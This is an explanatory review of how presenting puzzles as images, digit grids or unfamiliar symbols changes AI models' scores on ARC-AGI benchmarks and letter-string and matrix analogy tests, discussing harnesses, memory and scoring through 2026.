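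When shown images, Gemini sometimes described a single cell as a small square or rectangle. Wen and colleagues think this happens when cell edges don't line up with the edges of the image patches, and they recommend making each cell about one and a half patches wide. Their evidence for this is weak. They tested that size in two runs, which scored 90 and 50 points on one grid and −33 and 45 on another. The images also had a coordinate printed inside each coloured cell, which may have helped Gemini locate objects but sometimes made it misread the colour.

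Wen and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions lead to better solutions, using only one of the puzzles. They scored each answer by the share of its cells that were correct. The median score was about 0.42 with images alone and about 0.69 when the model received rows, columns, JSON and an image together. Rows and columns without JSON or an image gave the lowest median, about 0.33, but one badly mistaken rule affected around half of those answers. An answer scoring 0.69 would also fail in ARC, where every cell has to be right. The experiment shows that encoding can matter a lot, but one puzzle is not enough to rank the combinations.

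### Pictures for the rule, digits for the answer

In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on all 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. They split each puzzle into two steps, finding the rule and applying it, and changed the encoding for one step at a time. In the first two columns below, the model found the rule from text or from pictures, then applied it using text. In the last column, it used pictures for both steps.

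| Model | Text, then text (% correct) | Pictures, then text (% correct) | Pictures, then pictures (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Using pictures to find a puzzle's rule raised accuracy by about 3 points in all three models, or roughly 12 puzzles out of 400, but using them to apply the rule lowered accuracy by 7 to 21 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognize overall patterns better in pictures and handle individual cells better in text.

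The two experiments measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the ConceptARC results, where o3 found the intended rule much less often from pictures. Beger and colleagues graded the rule itself, and the model had only the pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the demonstrations again as text before it applied the rule, so it could notice and fix a rule that didn't fit. That model had also seen the puzzle in two encodings, while the model in the first column had seen the same text twice. The gain of 3 points may therefore come from having both encodings and not from any strength of pictures.

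Pictures also helped models check their answers. When o4-mini reviewed its answers as text and tried again, up to three times, its score rose from 42.25 to 43.25 per cent. Turning the answer into a picture before each check raised the score to 44.75 per cent, and using both methods together raised it to 46.75 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, from 35 to 42.25 per cent, without any change to the underlying model.

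### Solving ARC with a vision model

Neural networks can solve many ARC puzzles from two-dimensional input, despite the poor scores on pictures. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision model from scratch on ARC puzzles, without using language. The model places the grid on a larger canvas and predicts the colour at each position of the answer. Before attempting a new puzzle, it trains briefly on that puzzle's demonstrations. This approach solved 60.4 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

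Like a screenshot, the canvas keeps the grid's two-dimensional layout, but each position holds an exact code for one of the ten colours, so the model never has to tell similar shades apart or work out which number a colour stands for. The failures of o3 and Gemini on pictures may therefore have more to do with how their image encoders handle small coloured squares than with two-dimensional input itself.

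Mondorf and colleagues trained this kind of vision model on their own generated puzzles and compared it with language models that read the grids as text. The vision model averaged 18 per cent on ConceptARC-100, far below Qwen3.5-27B's 63 per cent but above Qwen3-32B's 11 per cent. It did best on "inside and outside", with 39 per cent, slightly better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It solved almost none of the puzzles about order. A two-dimensional layout plausibly helps a model detect what encloses what, but helps less with sorting or counting. However, these models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

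### Where the scores stood in December 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and scores have since risen far higher. In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, the best program solved about 54 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3 scored 76 per cent on a different set with low effort and 88 per cent with high effort. Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64 per cent on the public evaluation set, which is somewhat easier.

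ARC-AGI-2 was at first much harder for models than ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, set to medium reasoning effort, the public evaluation puzzles as digits. It solved 77 and 81 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 in two runs, but about 23 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private set.

A year later, four teams passed 85 per cent, according to results the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent. Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, contest entries are built specifically for these puzzles and have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of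 general-purpose models.

These results settle whether machines can solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but not how much the encoding matters. A contest entry receives the grids as data and can convert them into any form its designer likes. Faisal credits the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt to each puzzle during the test. A system that adapts this way may also be learning a better way to read the grid, and it's impossible to distinguish that from better reasoning using a single score.

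The human baseline is also less precise than it may seem. Wen and colleagues note that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. Every puzzle can therefore be solved from a picture, but an average person wouldn't necessarily solve them all. A score of 91.25 per cent may be below what people can achieve as a group and still well above what a typical person would achieve.

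## How much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 came from how the games were shown to models?

ARC-AGI-3 replaces static puzzles with games that the solver has to learn by playing. When the games came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100 per cent and leading AI models 0.26 per cent. People play on a screen, but the official tests give models each screen as a grid of numbers. Later experiments suggest that this format lowered models' scores by many points, probably in part because the grids are so long that a model soon runs out of room to keep a record of the game. Giving a model a better memory also raised its score a great deal, even with the same grids.

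### Games without instructions

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a player sees a frame, which is a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The game then shows the next frame, or a short series of frames if something moves, and waits for as long as the player needs.

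No ARC-AGI-3 game explains its rules or goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things out. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections in a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. Level 3 adds a horizontal mirror line that can move.

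A frame has 4,096 cells, while the largest grid in the earlier ARC puzzles has 900. One frame takes about 4,000 tokens when written as text, and a single action can return several frames.

### What a score of 100 per cent means

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt of up to 30 minutes. A game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. For many games, six or more did. As with ARC-AGI-2, this doesn't mean a typical person could solve every game.

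The score depends on how many actions a solver needs compared with a human baseline. For each level, the Foundation sets the baseline at the median number of actions among the people who finished it, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of finishers is even. If four of the ten testers finish a level, in 30, 40, 50 and 90 actions, the baseline is 50. The six who got stuck don't affect it, so a model that matches the baseline has done as well as or better than eight of the ten testers. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated from the official game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

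The score for a level is:

(baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. Without the square it would score 50 per cent. The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions, gets 25 per cent of the 6/15 those levels are worth, or 10 per cent for the game. A model can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low.

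A model that beats the baseline earns extra credit up to a limit, but published accounts of that limit differ. The formula in the Foundation's report caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132 per cent, although the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115 per cent. Han and colleagues describe the official scorer as squaring the ratio first and then capping the result at 115 per cent.

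The two versions give the same score on any level where the model is slower than the baseline. They can still give different scores for a whole game, because the first version lets extra credit on one level make up for slowness on another. Suppose a model finishes the first four levels in half the baseline number of actions, then takes one and a half times the baseline on the fifth. Its score for the game is 100 per cent, the maximum, under the first version and 91 per cent under the second. The Foundation's methodology page gives the version in use, which matters when comparing scores near the top.

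### Could models read the numbers?

In the official tests at launch, every model got the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win, and no tools. The Foundation wanted to keep out any harness built for these games. A harness is the software around a model that decides what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Foundation reasoned that the score would partly reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers. It wanted to know how a model does unprepared, like a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time.

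This policy raises the possibility that models failed because they couldn't make sense of the grids. The Foundation's report argues against this using results from two games. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one built by researchers at Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent both with and without the harness. The Foundation concludes that neither frame perception nor input format limits leading models.

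The TR87 result shows that the numbers contain enough information for Opus 4.6 to solve that game, but the format may still have made it harder. The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search its earlier frames and transform them. This is similar to letting a person copy a string of digits onto squared paper before solving a puzzle. The harness also improved the model's memory, so we can't tell from the jump from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent which kind of help mattered.

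A score of zero on BP35 doesn't show whether the format was to blame either, because the model may have misread the frames, or read them correctly and never worked out the rules. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did finish the game with the harness that Han and colleagues built, taking 534 actions compared with a human baseline of 651.

Later work supports the narrower claim that models can succeed with text. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues gave models the usual grids of numbers. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98 per cent. Both scores are slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went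 badly and kept the better result. The harness also helps models read the grids, because a program can pick out rows, columns and shapes exactly.

### Replacing the numbers with pictures

Han and colleagues came closer to testing the format directly. They took GPT-5.6 Sol, set it to its maximum reasoning effort and changed the official harness one step at a time. The first step replaced the grids of numbers with images. These are the scores on the 25 public games, with each row adding to the one above:

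| Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with grids as text | 13.33 |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, which the model summarises when it gets too long | 65.82 |
| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05 |
| A store of all past frames, which the model can look through and enlarge | 94.10 |
| A tool for reading exact pixel colours | 99.00 |

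GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34 points lower with the text format in the first step, but the format may not explain the whole difference because the software used to run the model also changed. The official score of 13.33 comes from a run through OpenAI's programming interface, while Han and colleagues ran all the other versions through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They treat the official score as an outside reference and consider only their own six versions directly comparable. Isolating the effect of the format would also require a run with text grids through Codex in the same simple harness. Codex normally keeps a model's earlier reasoning, so if any of it carried over, memory would account for some of the 34 points.

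The second step, raising the limits on actions and time, added about 4 points. To save money, the official tests stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes more actions than that earns less than 4 per cent anyway, but a model stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at every later level.

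Han and colleagues also switched the finished harness from images back to text grids and changed nothing else. This time, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well with text as with images, although it needed slightly more actions. It also used more tokens with text, averaging 71.9 million per game compared with 30.7 million with images.

A small advantage for images could be hard to see here, because a score of 99 leaves almost no room for improvement. The image version was also not purely visual, because its last tool reports the colours of chosen pixels as numbers. The model could use it to check exact values when the picture was unclear. Adding that tool raised the score by 5 points.

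### Which pictures are easy to read?

On static ARC puzzles, the models of 2025 did far worse with pictures than with digits. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer, which may be enough to explain the change. Answering is also easier in these games, because a player presses a key or clicks on a cell instead of writing out a grid of digits.

The pictures don't need much detail. At the normal size, each cell is 8 × 8 pixels and the frame takes about 308 tokens, so one token covers about 13 cells. The text grids use roughly one token per cell. Halving the picture's width and height, so that one token covered 53 cells, left the score about the same. Shrinking it to a quarter of the normal width, with about 200 cells per token, lowered the score, and doubling the width didn't help.

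The kind of picture matters more. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in three dimensions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99.00 to 84.12 per cent, and the number of actions it needed rose from 9,126 to 20,640. The rules and goals were the same, so presentation had a sizeable effect even with the best harness. Some of that effect may come from lost information, since an object in a 3D scene can hide whatever is behind it. Han and colleagues don't compare people's performance on the two versions.

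GPT-5.6 Sol also still has trouble with some pictures that most people can read. It correctly answered 41.0 per cent of 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines when it saw each image once, and 63.2 per cent when it could enlarge parts of the image and read pixels. The human reference is 92.3 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 frames are easier to read because they are made of large blocks of flat colour, so success with them is little evidence of how well a model reads images in general.

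### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI found a large improvement from changing how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier work it could see, without involving pictures. The model writes private reasoning before it acts, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. The harness also began dropping the oldest parts of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

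Each frame takes about 4,000 characters, so the record has room for about 43 frames. The human baselines for the public games average nearly 700 actions per game. Unlike human testers, a model that had reached the later levels could therefore see only a small fraction of what had happened, and it had to work out the game again from that fraction before every move.

OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to start its reasoning over.

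The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent with 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, but these scores seem to come from different games. Han and colleagues calculated from the published results that Opus 5 scored 40.68 per cent on the public games in the official harness, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored even with the two settings on.

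Chollet, ARC's creator, accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI makes them available to all users of its interface and didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that comparisons may be unequal when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

### Why the gains don't add up

It's tempting to divide the gap into parts, with 34 points for the format, 25 for memory and whatever is left for reasoning. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't allow this. Here they are arranged by format and memory:

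| | Text (%) | Images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 | 47.3 |
| Better memory | 38.3 | 65.8 |
| Full harness from Han and colleagues | about the same as images | 99.0 |

If the two gains were independent, images and better memory together would give a score of 13.3 + 34.0 + 25.0 = 72.3 per cent. The closest combination tested scored 65.8 per cent, even with higher limits on actions and time. The 6.5-point shortfall may not mean much, since the two teams built their memory differently. The bottom row is stronger evidence that the gains are not independent, because images add 34 points when they are the first change to the official harness and almost nothing when they are the last.

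One likely reason is that images and better memory partly solve the same problem. Han and colleagues suggest that images help by saving tokens. Seven frames take up about 28,000 tokens as text but only about 2,200 as images, which leaves the model more room for its record of the game and its reasoning. This saving matters much less when a harness stores every frame and lets the model look back at any of them. If that explanation is right, much of the text format's disadvantage came from grids that were too long for the memory the official harness provided, rather than from difficulty reading numbers.

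The other reason is the limit of 100 per cent. A model that already scores 99 can't gain 34 points from anything.

How much the text format lowered scores depended on the harness. In the official harness, it may have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by as much as 34 points, while in a much better harness the effect was close to zero. The effect on the models at launch could be different again. These experiments did not give images to the models behind the original 0.26 per cent score, and a weaker model might have scored close to zero in any format.

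### One model under two harnesses

The Foundation now publishes results for two harnesses, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI's two settings do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives one model's scores under both conditions. The games came from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps off the web and uses to test companies' models.

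| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The best-known figures, 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the adapter, are the highest scores for each and come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, scores were 36 to 60 points higher in the adapter. More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter, where medium effort already reached 98.4 per cent. The full test at high effort also cost less in the adapter, at $18,817 compared with $40,705 in the Standard harness.

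TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That setting presumably leaves little private reasoning to preserve, so how the adapter handles the game's history may matter as much as the reasoning it preserves. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

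The definitions of the two harnesses cover only memory, not how the model sees the frames. If the frames arrived as text in both, GPT-6 Astra could read the numbers well enough to get a nearly perfect score. That would support the Foundation's view that the format does not limit leading models, at least for this model with this much memory. But the model lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes.

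Astra may cope with such long input because of how it plays. The Foundation observed that Astra wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the current position. This shorthand was in effect a much shorter encoding of each long grid. A model can work this way only if its shorthand is kept from one move to the next.

TNW also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and better memory. When both models use the Standard harness, the difference is 55 points.

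### The trouble with the public games

The comparison of text and images used only the 25 public games, which the Foundation regards as a demonstration, not a valid measure of progress. These games are easier than the private ones, and anyone building a harness can study them. The Foundation illustrates this with a harness that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human players' moves. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games but 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones.

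The public games may also have been in the models' training data. Han and colleagues say they can't rule this out, since both of their main models were released after the games. The Foundation had already seen signs of this with the earlier puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of digits, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours.

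Prior knowledge could distort a comparison of formats. A player who already knows a game's rules needs to learn less from each frame, so a hard-to-read format would lower its score less than in a new game. On unfamiliar games, text and images might therefore not be nearly tied in the full harness, and the first jump, from 13.33 to 47.32 per cent, might be a different size.

Chance also affects the scores because there are so few games. Each game is worth 4 points of the total, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost its 1 point in the full harness entirely on one game, LS20. Han and colleagues repeated that version three times and got 99.00, 98.90 and 99.23 per cent, so its score is stable. They don't report repeats of the earlier steps, where scores could easily vary more because the model finishes some games and gets stuck in others.

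GPT-6 Astra's results show that memory also makes a large difference on the private games. Measuring the effect of format would still require testing the same model on those games with text and images, while keeping the means of access and memory the same.

### Scores at the end of 2026

By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. The Foundation's results of 4 December, as Faisal reports them, show how much these scores depend on the harness. This table combines the two:

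| Model | Higher score (%) | Standard harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 49.8 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their higher scores with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably did too. The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are 31 points apart in the Standard harness but almost level in their higher scores.

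Many smaller models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 and 2.82 per cent on the same two tests. Models that do so well on ARC-AGI-2 can evidently handle some kinds of grid. But the ARC-AGI-3 games have larger grids, a long history to remember and rules that the player has to find by experiment, and we can't tell from these scores which of these difficulties causes the models to fail.

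Tufa Labs scored 72.56 per cent to win the Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 contest for specially built systems. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the best-paper prize. Their method gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. Fox also led the Duke team that obtained the 97.1 per cent score on TR87.

The leading models now do better than a typical person under either harness, if OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average tester is about right. That estimate covers the public games, and the average tester would probably score lower on the harder private ones. The launch announcement used 100 per cent as the human score, far above the estimate for the average tester, so about half of the advertised gap on the public games came from the choice of human baseline.

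## Do unfamiliar symbols test the handling of novelty or the cost of decoding?

A model that has practised on thousands of puzzles in one format may solve the next one without much reasoning. To check for this, evaluators sometimes rewrite a test in symbols the model is unlikely to have practised with, and treat any fall in its score as a sign that it was relying on memory. But unfamiliar symbols also take more work to read, so a fall from 80 per cent in the usual format to 60 per cent in a strange one could mean either that practice inflated the first score or that the difficulty of decoding lowered the second.

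If practice gave the model shortcuts that work only in the usual format, the 80 per cent overstates how well the model reasons. But practice also makes a format easy to read, as it does for someone who has learned the Cyrillic alphabet. That helps an evaluator who wants to measure reasoning, because less of the score then depends on decoding.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

Researchers have argued about this at length over letter-string puzzles, such as this one:

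```
a b c d  →  a b c e
i j k l  →  ?
```

In the top row, the last letter moves one step along the alphabet, so most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and 57 university students. GPT-3 did better overall, mainly because of its lead on the simplest puzzles, in which the two rows differ only in their letters. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without any training on the task.

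Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss such puzzles, so GPT-3 may have met them in training. They shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. These are its first 14 letters:

```
x y l k w b f z t n j r q a
```

Here is the same puzzle in the shuffled alphabet, with each letter swapped for the one in the same position:

```
x y l k  →  x y l w
t n j r  →  ?
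```

The letter after k is now w and the letter after r is q, so the answer is t n j q. The two puzzles have the same structure, but a solver who knows the ordinary alphabet by heart has to look up every step in the new alphabet.

Hodel and West's main test also doubled the step, so that x y l k became x y l b and the answer was t n j a. The 121 students remained accurate, while GPT-3 got less than 10 per cent right on four of the six kinds of puzzle. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at putting letters back in order. Hodel and West point out that both tasks need only letters already in the string, and they take GPT-3's success as a sign that it could process the shuffled alphabet. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-3 mainly had trouble finding the right letter in an unfamiliar list.

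As a further check, they tried the shuffled alphabet with single steps. GPT-3 kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on every kind of puzzle but one. That is a low threshold, because a model could lose more than two thirds of its accuracy from the new alphabet alone and still meet it.

The students' results show that the shuffled puzzles are easy for people who can see the alphabet, but not that looking up a letter is equally easy for GPT-3, which had to answer at once with no written working. The change of encoding affected one kind of solver more than the other, which researchers call a solver-by-format interaction. This could happen because the more affected solver had memorised puzzles or because it found the shuffled alphabet harder to decode.

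Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet in smaller steps, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of non-letter symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse, especially with the symbols. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75 per cent on these puzzles, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent.

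People also struggled with puzzles that added a complication, such as a second row with its letters doubled or in reverse order. On these, they averaged 36 per cent and GPT-4 averaged 27 per cent, and people did much worse with symbols than with letters.

Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter comes just before or after a given letter in each alphabet. The models were usually right, so they could read the alphabets at least one step at a time. A whole puzzle requires working out the rule and taking several of these steps, and the models again had to answer immediately. Somebody who can easily find any one letter in a list might still lose track doing all of this in their head.

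### Counting or analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, where they attributed the failures to counting. Solving a shuffled puzzle requires working out where letters stand in the list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. So Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

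In one puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and GPT-4 has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to find each letter's position in that alphabet. The program showed that v and m are two places apart, so GPT-4 moved f two places along and got the correct answer, k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or that position mattered.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but significantly worse without it. The result was nearly the same with a new shuffled alphabet, so it probably didn't come from memorizing the puzzles Hodel and West published.

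However, the version of GPT-4 with code could reason step by step in writing as well as count, while the version without code was told to give only the answer. Written reasoning might have been enough by itself to produce the improvement. In the 2026 family puzzles with invented words, a small reasoning budget removed nearly all of the gap without code. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have shown how much of the improvement came from counting.

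Results within the code condition are better evidence about counting. In ten of the puzzles, GPT-4 had to extend a string by a letter two steps further on. It solved only the one in which it used code to measure the gap. In the other nine, it assumed a gap of one step. This fits the counting explanation, though ten puzzles is a very small sample.

GPT-4 with code did as well as people, but the error counts that Webb and colleagues list imply that it solved only 40 of 60 puzzles with single steps and 30 of 60 with double steps. In 23 of its 50 errors, it applied a different rule that also fitted the example. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the shuffled order, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. If the next string is h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. A solver who gives the second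 answer has still found an analogy. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, 39 per cent of people's errors were of this kind.

Webb and colleagues compare the counting problem to a test for young children that demands an unrelated skill, so a child can fail without lacking the ability being tested. Finding positions is arguably part of the analogy, however. In their original paper, they valued letter strings as a test of re-representation, which means recasting a problem so that the analogy is easier to find, and turning letters into positions does that. Still, it seems fair to credit GPT-4 with the re-representation, because it introduced this conversion itself and used the program only for counting.

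### Matrices made of digits

Unfamiliar symbols don't always lower a model's score. Webb and colleagues' first study also included a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes. Here is a simple example of the text version:

```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]
```

The numbers go up by one along each row, so the missing number is 6. GPT-3 did better on these puzzles than 40 students. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the text version removes some of the work, because a solver who sees shapes has to separate their size, number and other features, while the digits are already separated.

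The change of format seems to have mattered little for people. The students made errors at a similar rate to 80 people who took the picture version in an earlier study. This is one of the few cases where researchers have human results for both digits and pictures. But the two groups were different people, and because each puzzle had only nine cells, the result may not apply to large ARC grids.

Changing the layout of digits within cells affected GPT-3 more than it affected people. In some puzzles, one cell in each row contains all the digits from the other two. This rule is easier to see when matching digits are in the same position within their cells. Scrambling the positions cut the odds of a correct answer by about half for people and by 94 per cent for GPT-3.

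Lewis and Mitchell also tried replacing the digits with symbols or moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell.

| Solver | Digits (% correct) | Symbols (% correct) | Blank moved (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

The models did almost as well with symbols as with digits, but far worse when the blank moved. GPT-4 always located the blank correctly, so it hadn't missed the change. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is also the next item in the text, which suits a system trained to predict the next token. When the blank is elsewhere, the model has to use cells that come after it. The models may have had less training on that arrangement, or it may be harder to read, and we can't tell which from these scores.

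Lewis and Mitchell found that unfamiliar symbols had a small effect, but they may have underestimated the harm. They left puzzles with rising or falling numbers out of the symbol version because symbols have no natural order. Webb and colleagues had found those puzzles especially hard for GPT-3, so the symbol version was probably a little easier.

### Sums in base 9 and renamed blocks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to 11 tasks, changing one assumption in each. For example, it swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game and used base 9 for addition. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently worse on the altered tasks, and in arithmetic some models fell from almost perfect accuracy to almost zero.

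Wu and colleagues checked whether a model had understood the new base by asking it which number follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed such checks. But a model that can take one step correctly may still make mistakes in a longer calculation, as it may with a shuffled alphabet.

The comparison between bases is more informative. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. The rules of base 8 are no simpler than those of base 9, so practice must account for much of the difference. The models may have memorised sums in base 8, or they may have learned to read and calculate in it, as a programmer does.

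Wu and colleagues did not test people. They expect that people would also do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure, but could manage them with enough time. They found that models did much worse in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10, even when given 16 worked examples.

Newer models can write out far more of the calculation, so the extra work is visible in their answers. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints responses to 66 + 50 in base 7. One method adds column by column and converts along the way, so that 6 + 5 is 11, or one seven and four left over. Another converts both numbers to base 10, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts that back to 146. Either way, the model does conversions that a sum in base 10 doesn't need, and it could make a mistake in any of them.

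Planning researchers made a similar test from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in 2024 that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved nearly all of the ordinary problems but only about half of the renamed ones. The solver also has to ignore the usual meanings of the new words, a difficulty that a shuffled alphabet doesn't add.

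### ARC grids without digits

The ARC puzzles raise the same question for more recent models. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols, so that 0 became !, 1 became ?, 2 became & and so on. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each set of puzzles with medium reasoning effort:

| Puzzles | Digits (% correct, two runs) | Symbols (% correct, two runs) |
|---|---|---|
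| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

On average, the symbols lowered GPT-5.2's score by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2. Runs with the same encoding differed by at most 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digits, meaning that in training on ARC puzzles it learned habits that work only with digits. They add that it may use numerical shortcuts, like those they found in o3's rules for the simpler ConceptARC puzzles. Symbols such as @ and % prevent shortcuts like sorting cells from smallest to largest.

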